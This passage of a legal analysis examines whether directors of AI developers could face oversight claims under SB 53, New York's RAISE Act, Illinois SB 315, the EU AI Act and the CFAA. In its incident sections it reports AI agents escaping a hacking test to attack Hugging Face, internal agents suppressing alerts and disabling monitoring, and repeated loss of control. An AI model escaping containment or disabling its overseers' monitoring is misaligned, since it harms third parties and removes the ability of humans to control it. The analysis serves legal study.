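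Under the vague clause, the same test result proves very little, because the company has promised only to apply safeguards it considers appropriate. If the managers honestly think a filter on biology questions is enough, the company has probably kept its promise, even if every outside expert disagrees. A court would have trouble finding a violation and even more trouble finding that the directors knew of one.

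A board can still knowingly break the vague clause. If the directors agree at a meeting that the safeguards are inadequate but approve the release to beat a competitor, the company has not applied safeguards that it considers appropriate. Because the test is the company's own opinion, the evidence would have to come from minutes, emails or witnesses.

| What the directors know | Precise clause | Vague clause |
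|---|---|---|
| 11 of 40 passed, and managers think the safeguards are adequate | Knowing violation | Probably no violation |
| 11 of 40 passed, and managers and directors think the safeguards are inadequate | Knowing violation | Probably a knowing violation |
| Nobody ran the test | Unclear, because the clause assumes a test without promising one | Unclear, because nobody has identified the risks |

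As the last row shows, even the precise clause has a gap. Its drafter should also have promised to run the test.

The vague clause would not be a sufficient framework by itself, because the act requires the developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and approaches the other listed subjects. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and could also point to the act's instruction that courts read it liberally to achieve its purposes.

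The bill's history helps the developers more. CalMatters shows that an earlier version would have required a safety protocol to describe testing procedures "in specific detail", but the legislature dropped those words. A developer could argue that the legislature considered requiring detail and decided against it. The legislature also dropped a requirement that, from 2030, independent auditors check whether each large developer had substantially complied with its protocol.

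SB 53 therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. This is unfortunate, because a precise clause is more useful to the public and to the staff who have to apply it. A precise clause does have one advantage for directors. If only one volunteer had passed the test, directors with a precise clause could show that they had followed a clear rule, whereas those relying on the vague clause would have to explain why they thought the safeguards were appropriate.

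### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach involved a problem of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for managing dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

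OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown that the model had this ability, and an internal safety group had agreed. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

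The Midas Project questioned the evidence as well as the interpretation. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not think the wording was ambiguous.

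If Calvin is right, OpenAI broke a promise that the act required it to keep, and an explanation in a safety report would not obviously change that. OpenAI would have been safer under the act if it had amended the framework before the release. If the wording was ambiguous, the Attorney General would have a harder case. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

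An oversight claim against the directors would be weaker than the claim against the company. Suppose lawyers and safety staff tell a board that the framework doesn't require a particular safeguard, and a court later decides that it does. The company has violated the statute, but the advice is good evidence that the directors didn't know this. Stockholders would have a stronger case if they found a memo in which the staff told the board that the safeguard was required and suggested calling the wording ambiguous if anyone complained.

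### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 a much more serious incident raised doubts about how much the act covers. OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, and it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

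KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident, both because the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and because the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The enacted text is less clear. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if no one is injured. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to that category, and only to tests designed to elicit such deception, while OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking.

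KQED may still be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, because the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, and it is debatable whether this was a "deceptive technique" against OpenAI. A later discovery fits that category better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it.

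OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. In August 2026, about a month after the attack, it said the act should go further, as Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that his department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. On November 16 he sued OpenAI, alleging in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

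The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The two laws in the caption are California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, though the allegation resembles an SB 53 claim. SB 53 requires a developer to follow an internal policy only if the policy is part of the developer's framework.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But he also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, neither of which SB 53's penalty section provides for. He may have chosen the laws he did for these remedies, or doubted that the attack violated SB 53.

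An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but in the same month four nonprofits sought an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are AI developers from the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups.

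None of this establishes what OpenAI's directors knew. Bonta's complaint is against the company, and an engineer may have seen signs of an escape without the board learning of them.

### What the act adds to the board's duty

Kahana, who studies AI governance at Stanford Law School, argues in *The Ungovernable Machine* that SB 53 strengthens oversight claims against directors. He analyzes AI systems that can change their own code or training so that later versions become better at improving themselves. He thinks the safety of these systems is a plausible candidate for a mission-critical risk, though he acknowledges no court has said so. For developers covered by SB 53, he adds a second basis for the board's duty. The statute requires a framework and regular reports on catastrophic risk, so in his view the duty is "anchored in statutory compliance", and stockholders don't have to infer it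 from the structure of the business.

SB 53 applies regardless of how many other products a developer sells, which helps address the doubt about whether model safety is mission critical at a company with many businesses, such as Google. A judge might still ask whether this legal duty is important enough to need the board's attention, but the directors could not argue that the law didn't cover the danger.

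The act also weakens the defence that Glasscock's reading of *Marchand* gave directors in unregulated fields. A director of a large developer would find it hard to say she thought catastrophic risk was purely a matter for management when the company has to publish a framework on it. The change is greatest for a board that never asks about the subject, because it has made no effort to learn whether the company is complying with a law written for companies like its own.

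Kahana therefore advises a company's general counsel to present safety to the board as a legal obligation, not as a category of business risk. This is sensible advice, but how counsel describes safety doesn't change what the statute requires. A test that the company commits to in its framework is a compliance matter, but if the framework doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable, that decision is still a business risk.

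He also warns that a failure to report to the Office of Emergency Services does not by itself prove bad faith, and that stockholders should treat it as one fact among others. An employee may have missed the deadline without any director's knowledge. The failure may also have had nothing to do with the company's loss, since filing a summary on time instead of two weeks late would probably not have prevented the pathogen attack. Breaking a promise to delay the release until better safeguards were ready would be much more closely connected to the deaths.

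Under the enacted text of SB 53, only the Attorney General can bring the civil action to recover a penalty. Kahana is therefore mistaken when he writes that a reporting failure may lead to penalties from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

His account of bad faith is also a little too generous to uninformed directors. He compares a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 with one that heard about the act and ignored it, and concludes that only the second has a bad-faith problem. He is right about a red-flag claim, because the first board received no warning. But the first board, like Blue Bell's, could face a reporting-system claim if it never tried to find out which safety laws applied to the company's main product.

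Most of SB 53, like the food regulations in *Marchand*, binds the company but not its directors personally. The act does not require the board to approve the framework. But it gives directors information that managers can't easily control. A large developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is violating the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with a director accused of wrongdoing in it.

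The act also bars all frontier developers from retaliating against these employees for raising such concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own superiors. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

In the version of the pathogen example where a manager two levels down withholds the testers' report, a tester could use the anonymous channel. The warning would then have to reach the directors within a quarter, though perhaps only after the release. This would be true even if the company had broken no promise in its framework, because employees can report dangers as well as violations. Once the directors had read the warning, they could not claim ignorance of it. They could still lawfully decide to keep selling the model if the framework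 allowed it, and stockholders would again be challenging a business decision.

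## Which other laws bear on a dangerous model?

SB 53 lets a large developer release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it, so a board needs to know whether any other law restricts that decision. New York's new law mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and Illinois adds an outside audit. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risk. A 1986 American computer-crime law, which doesn't mention AI, may also apply when a model breaks into someone else's network.

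These differences affect what directors can knowingly violate. If a law only requires a company to publish its test results, directors violate it by hiding a bad result, but not by publishing the result and releasing the model anyway.

### New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that she did so on condition that the legislature passed agreed amendments. She signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they removed this ban and a requirement for annual audits.

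In the pathogen example, where the directors read the testers' report and approve the release, the ban would have let stockholders argue that the directors approved an unlawful release and not just a risky one. Stockholders would still have had to prove that the directors knew the risk was unreasonable, and a director might honestly have thought a 2% chance of catastrophe was worth taking. But the directors could not have treated the release as purely a business decision.

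New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a company's revenue now determines whether it counts as large, instead of computing power. Developers generally have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, while California usually allows 15 days. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the 72-hour deadline correctly but also says that developers must audit their safety protocols, which only the original act required.

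A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A properly adopted rule would itself be positive law. If a rule specified what an incident report must contain, directors would find it harder to say they had misunderstood a vague statute.

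### Audits in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires the kind of audit that New York abandoned. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require an annual independent audit. The audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

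The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, so a clean audit doesn't mean the model is safe. If the company's framework contains only a vague promise, the auditor may be able to confirm that managers chose safeguards they thought appropriate, but not that the safeguards work.

An audit could still matter a great deal in an oversight suit. If the board received an audit report that the company had skipped a promised biology test, and someone later used the model to make a pathogen, the report might count as a red flag under Zurn's test. The directors could answer, as Boeing's did, that managers were already fixing the problem. A careful board would read the full report, because managers have a reason to soften criticism of themselves in a summary.

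California passed two laws on outside assessment of AI in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary, so a developer that doesn't ask for verification has not broken that law.

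A voluntary assessment can create evidence of what directors knew. If a verification organisation finds that a model's safeguards fail and reports this to the directors, the directors can't later claim ignorance. Directors may decline an assessment because it is expensive or duplicates other tests, but declining one because they fear what it would find could itself be evidence of bad faith.

### The EU requires developers to reduce risk

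The EU AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
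- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The duty to mitigate matters most for a board. A company that publishes accurate test results and then releases the pathogen model without safeguards may comply with SB 53, but it would struggle to show the Commission that it had mitigated the risk.

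The AI Act does not specify how much risk may remain, so directors still have some discretion. A 2025 code of practice narrows that discretion for developers that sign its safety chapter. They agree to define in advance which systemic risks they will accept and not to proceed with a model that exceeds those limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, while Meta declined. The code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign may show its compliance with the act in another way. Breaking the code is therefore not automatically illegal, but it would be evidence that the company had failed in its binding duty to mitigate risk.

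The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times Illinois's maximum for a first violation. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Directors who knowingly ignored such a demand would find it hard to argue that the law left the matter to their judgment.

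Stockholders in a Delaware court would still have to show that European law counts as "applicable positive law", the phrase used in the Disney decision, which doesn't limit it to American law. Delaware judges have also considered oversight claims about foreign law without dismissing them because the law was foreign. In 2015 China's competition regulator fined the chip company Qualcomm $975 million, and stockholders alleged that its directors had ignored earlier warnings, including antitrust cases in South Korea and Japan. In *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters' Pension Trust Fund v. Jacobs* (2016), the Court of Chancery dismissed their claim because they had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. For a similar reason, the UK fine in the Marriott case did not help stockholders.

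Foreign law is probably positive law for this purpose, though neither decision squarely settles the question. A company that sells its models in Europe has to obey European law there, and an EU fine costs stockholders as much as a California fine of the same size. Directors would have a better defence for breaking a foreign law if obeying it meant breaking an American one.

### When a developer's agents break into other computers

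In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). As Alston & Bird (2026) explain, a person who knowingly exploits a flaw to get into another organisation's systems commits a crime, but it is less clear whether a crime has occurred when an AI agent does the same.

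The difficulty is the state of mind that the CFAA requires. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, set out the relevant offences:

| Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| Entering a computer as part of a fraud | Intent to defraud |
| Sending code that damages a computer | Knowingly sending it and intending the damage |
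| Entering a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage |

They argue that a company might be guilty of the last offence if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model a way to reach the internet.

That argument is incomplete because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. A developer that carelessly leaves an agent a way out of a test may not have intended it to enter anyone's computer.

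Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases, but neither involved the kind of unintended access that occurs when an agent escapes from a test. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker's remote software update allegedly caused damage that the company hadn't intended. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update, so in both cases the access was deliberate and only the damage was unintended.

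It is also uncertain whose state of mind counts. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered a shopping assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. When a customer asked the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, and the customer's own browser then contacted Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges treated the assistant as a tool and the customer as the person who accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity.

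If an agent is a tool, a developer running its own test is the most likely user, because there is no customer and the agent may contact the victim directly from the developer's systems. But this only helps identify who accessed the victim's computer. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer intended the access, and its engineers may have meant the agent to attack only a practice target. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and Ropes & Gray list direct contact with another company's servers among the questions the judges left open.

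Prosecutors may not bring a test case soon. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. But in June 2026 the President ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI. A Justice Department task force will also write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving advanced AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) reports that two senators have proposed extending the CFAA to the operators of AI agents.

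Victims can sue under the CFAA, but they too must prove a violation. California's AB 316 helps plaintiffs in other civil cases by barring defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

A second intrusion would put directors at much greater legal risk than the first. Suppose the testers tell the board that agents in the last test broke into two companies, that the route the agents used is still open, and that closing it would take a month. Suppose the board then orders another test the next day. If agents broke in again, the directors could not claim to be surprised, though a court would still have to decide whether expecting an intrusion amounts to intending one.

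### Why the White House accord is not positive law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

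Congress did not enact the accord, and no agency adopted it as a regulation. A board that agreed to have a safety committee and then abolished it would break a public promise but would not violate positive law. The payment card standard in the Marriott case was not positive law either.

Like NIST's voluntary framework, the accord could become binding through a company's SB 53 framework, and it could also serve as evidence. If a company's chief executive has promised the president a board committee on superintelligence, the company would struggle to argue that the subject was too minor for its board.

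A court order is positive law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that nonprofits are suing AI developers under California's Unfair Competition Law to halt further development. If a judge ordered a halt, directors who knowingly let the work continue would violate the law, even though no statute forbids the work.

### What a knowing violation would look like

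| Law | Main duty | In force | Maximum penalty | Example of a knowing violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Directors delay an incident report until after a funding round |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual independent audit, as well as publishing and reporting | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Directors cancel the audit because it might delay a launch |
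| California SB 813 | None for a developer that doesn't seek verification | January 1, 2027 | None for declining verification | None from declining verification |
| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Directors release a model in Europe knowing that its safeguards don't work |
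| CFAA | Do not intentionally enter computers without authorisation | 1986 | Up to 20 years in prison for some offences, plus fines and damages | Directors approve using agents to steal a competitor's files |

### Can a board ignore a state law that Washington opposes?

The federal government has spent a year trying to override, or "preempt", state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's AI act, but the state replaced the act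 before any court ruled.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a weaker form of preemption that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, and that Democrats will control both chambers from January.

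Under Trahan's version, Illinois's audit duty would probably survive if the federal act required less. But if a state law had stricter audit rules and looser incident reporting rules than the federal act, someone would have to decide whether it was stricter overall. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet public, so a board can't rely on the details.

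Directors should assume that a state law binds the company once it takes effect, unless Congress preempts it or a court blocks it. An executive order or a pending lawsuit doesn't suspend it. If the directors think a law is invalid, the company can challenge it in court while complying. They should also check who any court order protects, since an injunction won by one developer may not cover the others.

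Directors who receive careful legal advice that a statute is invalid are in a better position than directors who ignore the statute because they expect Congress to repeal it. Complying is usually safer, because publishing a framework or hiring an auditor costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Preemption would also leave much of the law in place. The original FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply generally and don't single out AI developers. Congress can't preempt the EU AI Act, so a company that released a systemic-risk model in Europe would still have to mitigate the model's risks there even if Congress preempted every state law on frontier models.

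## When is a knowing violation of law bad faith?

A developer that skips a safety test required by statute can start selling its model sooner, and the penalty may be tiny compared with the extra revenue. Delaware directors who deliberately break the law for profit act in bad faith, but in practice most disputes are about what the directors knew. Stockholders who can prove the directors knew they were breaking the law must also show what the violation cost the company, which may be very little.

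### Why profit is no defence

A bribery case illustrates the rule. Metro Communication invested about $31 million in Fidelity Brazil, a venture set up to invest in South American telecommunications. According to Metro's complaint, some of the venture's employees bribed officials for permits in 1998, while management reported to investors that the permit process was going smoothly. The press exposed the bribery in April 2000, and Metro lost most of its investment.

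Strine (2004), in *Metro Communication Corp. BVI v. Advanced Mobilecomm Technologies Inc*, held that managers "may not choose to manage an entity in an illegal fashion", even if they believe the crime will be profitable. It therefore didn't matter that the permits may well have been worth more than the bribes.

The claims against each manager depended on when they found out. Managers who allegedly knew about the bribes in 1998 faced claims over both the bribery and the misleading reports. Strine dismissed the claims over the reports against managers who apparently learned of the bribery only in early 1999, because they hadn't known the reports were misleading when they approved them. But those managers then kept asking Metro for more money without correcting the false impression, and he let claims over that conduct proceed.

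A director of an AI developer could be in the same position as the managers who found out late. Suppose she learns in March that the company released a model in January without a test it had promised in its framework. She did not knowingly approve an unlawful release, but from March she knows about the violation and knows that the company's published report on the model may be false. If she votes to leave the report uncorrected, stockholders can base a claim on that vote.

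### Massey's record on mine safety

Massey Energy was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the country's deadliest mining accident in 40 years.

Investigators commissioned by the state's governor blamed the explosion on three failures. The mine's ventilation did not clear methane. Workers had not spread enough crushed limestone, which stops coal dust from igniting. Broken water sprayers could not put out small fires. Regulations covered the ventilation and the limestone. About 79% of the 1,803 dust samples that federal inspectors took after the explosion did not comply.

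Massey had been in trouble for years. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including wilfully violating safety standards, over a fire that had killed two miners. That year it also agreed to pay $20 million over alleged water pollution. A jury had already awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said Massey fired him for reporting violations. In a 2005 memo, Don Blankenship, the chief executive, had told mine superintendents to "run coal" and ignore requests to do anything else, including building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation. He wrote a few days later that people had misunderstood him.

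Massey's board had set up a safety committee in 2008 to settle an earlier derivative suit, and the committee reported every quarter. The directors pointed out that Massey's violations per inspection day were close to the industry average, and that citations were rising because regulators had become stricter with every mining company.

Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, thought these arguments would deserve careful attention at a trial, but he believed the stockholders had alleged enough to reach one. The number of citations had risen every year from 2005 to 2009, when it reached 10,653, and the board had left Blankenship in charge throughout. A judge could infer that the directors were not making a sincere effort to ensure compliance.

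Strine's legal reasoning starts from Delaware's corporation statute, which lets people form corporations only for lawful business. Directors therefore can't be loyal to a corporation while knowingly making it seek profit by breaking the law. As he put it, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors who dislike a law may lobby against it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

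This is a strong statement of the rule, but the case was a poor test of it. The stockholders asked Strine to stop Massey's merger with another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources. He refused, so his view of the oversight claims was a prediction about how they would fare. He also had doubts about the case against Blankenship, because a man who wanted to make money from a mine had little reason to run it in a way that might destroy it.

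The head of an AI developer could say the same about a catastrophe that ruins the company. This would be a good answer to an allegation that he expected the catastrophe, but a weaker one to an allegation that he knew the company was skipping legally required safety tests, because people often break safety rules believing nothing will go wrong.

### Ordering, permitting and failing to notice

Directors can be involved in a violation to very different degrees. In the earlier example, an AI developer's framework promises an outside biology test before each release, so SB 53 requires that test.

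| | What happens | Stockholders' best claim | What they must prove about the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The board votes to release a model without the test | Bad faith in approving an illegal plan | They knew the test was legally required |
| Permitting | The board learns that managers keep skipping the test and does nothing | Red-flag claim | They knew about the violations and consciously failed to respond |
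| Failing to notice | Managers skip the test and nobody tells the board | Reporting-system claim | They knew they were making no real effort to monitor compliance |

Shapira calls the first type a business-plan claim, or a *Massey* claim. It should be the simplest type because stockholders object to something the directors did, but judges usually have to infer the plan from evidence such as how openly the company defied the law and how much of its business was illegal. Shapira thinks 100 violations in 400 transactions suggest bad faith more strongly than 1,000 in a million.

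Pay and staffing can also reveal a plan. Walmart's stockholders alleged that the company gave large bonuses to pharmacists who attracted opioid customers but bought too little database capacity to monitor suspicious prescriptions. An AI developer might similarly reward managers for launching on time and employ too few people to run the tests it had promised. This would be useful evidence, though rapid growth could also leave a safety team understaffed.

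It can be hard to tell whether directors permitted a violation or failed to notice it, since both look like inaction. A single warning may be enough to show that they knew. In *Garfield v. Allen*, a stockholder wrote to the directors that an award to the chief executive broke the company's pay plan, and they did nothing. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that the letter could put them on notice.

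A watchdog could try this with an AI developer by writing to the board and identifying the clause of the framework that the company had broken. The letter would count for more if the breach were obvious from the documents. An accusation alone usually isn't enough. Stockholders of the retailer J.C. Penney argued that a $50 million settlement over false price advertising should have warned its directors about later violations, but the company had admitted no wrongdoing, and the claim failed.

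Warnings can also become outdated. In 2005 the delivery company UPS made an agreement with a regulator after breaking rules on cigarette deliveries. It then complied for several years before violations began again. The court held that the 2005 agreement gave the directors no reason to think the company's controls had stopped working.

### The ignored warnings at AmerisourceBergen

*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) is a clearer example of directors who allegedly permitted a violation. Vials of cancer drugs contain slightly more than the stated dose, and the surplus is not meant for patients. A subsidiary of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen collected the surplus and sold it in syringes. Shapira reports that this broke several regulations and cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in criminal and civil penalties.

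The directors had hired a law firm to look for violations, but over the following years the minutes of the board and its audit committee never mentioned what the firm had found. The company had also disclosed a Justice Department subpoena in its annual report. Directors sign that report, so Glasscock inferred that they knew about the underlying problem, and he let the claim proceed.

AmerisourceBergen's board, like Boeing's in the 2026 decision, knew of compliance problems. Boeing's directors kept hearing what managers were doing about incorrect stamping, and Zurn accepted this as a response even though the problem persisted. AmerisourceBergen's directors paid for an investigation and apparently never asked for the result. An AI developer's board that commissions an outside safety review should therefore put the findings on a later agenda and record what it decides to do about them.

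The AmerisourceBergen suit never reached trial. After it survived a motion to dismiss, a new director joined the board, investigated the claims as a one-man committee, and concluded that pursuing them was not in the company's interests. In 2023 the Court of Chancery let him end the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

Shapira objects to this outcome. He asks why, if directors can't make a business decision to break the law, another director should be able to make a business decision to drop the claims against them. The harm in such cases often falls on outsiders, whose interests the committee isn't there to protect. His objection has some force, but the claim belongs to the company, and a lawsuit that costs more than it recovers hurts the company again. Judges could reasonably ask for better evidence that the claims are weak before letting a committee end them.

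### Facebook's alleged breach of a regulator's order

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that barred it from misleading users about the privacy of their data. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The next year Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order.

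Stockholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, and other directors and officers had knowingly let the company violate the order. Shapira writes that the claims survived a motion to dismiss because the complaint described "recidivist lawbreaking". An order of this kind makes knowledge easier to prove than a general statute because it names the company, deals with something the company has already done, and usually follows negotiations its leaders know about.

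Zuckerberg controlled most of the stockholders' votes, so he could replace the directors who were supposed to supervise him. The stockholders also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect him from personal liability. If so, the directors had used the company's money for a purpose other than the company's interests, which is a separate kind of bad faith. The same problem would arise at an AI developer if a regulator considered personally suing a founder with similar voting power.

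The trial began in July 2025, and on the second day the parties settled for $190 million, payable to the company, which by then was called Meta. This was one of the largest recoveries in an oversight case, but less than 4% of the FTC penalty. Because the parties settled, the judge never decided what Zuckerberg and the others had known.

If an AI developer settled an SB 53 case by accepting specific obligations from a court, its directors would be in a similar position to Facebook's. They could hardly call those obligations vague or claim not to know about them.

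### Can a board treat SB 53's penalty as a cost?

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that threshold. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Suppose this larger developer has promised six weeks of outside biology testing before each release. A rival is about to launch a similar model. The finance department sends the board a memo:

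- Releasing the model now, without the test, would earn an extra $300 million.
- The penalty for skipping the test would be at most $1 million.
- There is a 50% chance that the Attorney General will find out and sue.

The expected penalty is 0.5 × $1 million, or $500,000, so the memo puts the expected gain at $299.5 million and recommends skipping the test. The directors discuss it for two hours and agree.

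This memo is close to a confession, because the directors could not have weighed the penalty without knowing that the company had a legal duty and that the plan would break it. For most decisions, such a memo would help the directors by showing that they informed themselves, estimated the risks and tried to make money for the stockholders. Here they would have been better off without it, though stockholders might then have found the same reasoning in emails.

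The directors' good intentions towards the stockholders don't help them, because profit was no defence in the bribery case either. The board could also have acted lawfully, since SB 53 would have let it amend the framework and publish its reasons. If it didn't because an announcement would be embarrassing, stockholders would have even better evidence that it knew what it was doing.

The directors might argue that some penalties are only prices. Shapira discusses a delivery company that tells its drivers to double-park and pays the fines. He thinks its directors would probably not be liable, whereas directors who told drivers to speed might be. To tell a price from a prohibition, he uses legal scholar Robert Cooter's test of whether the penalty rises for repeat offenders. Parking fines typically stay the same, while penalties for speeding go up.

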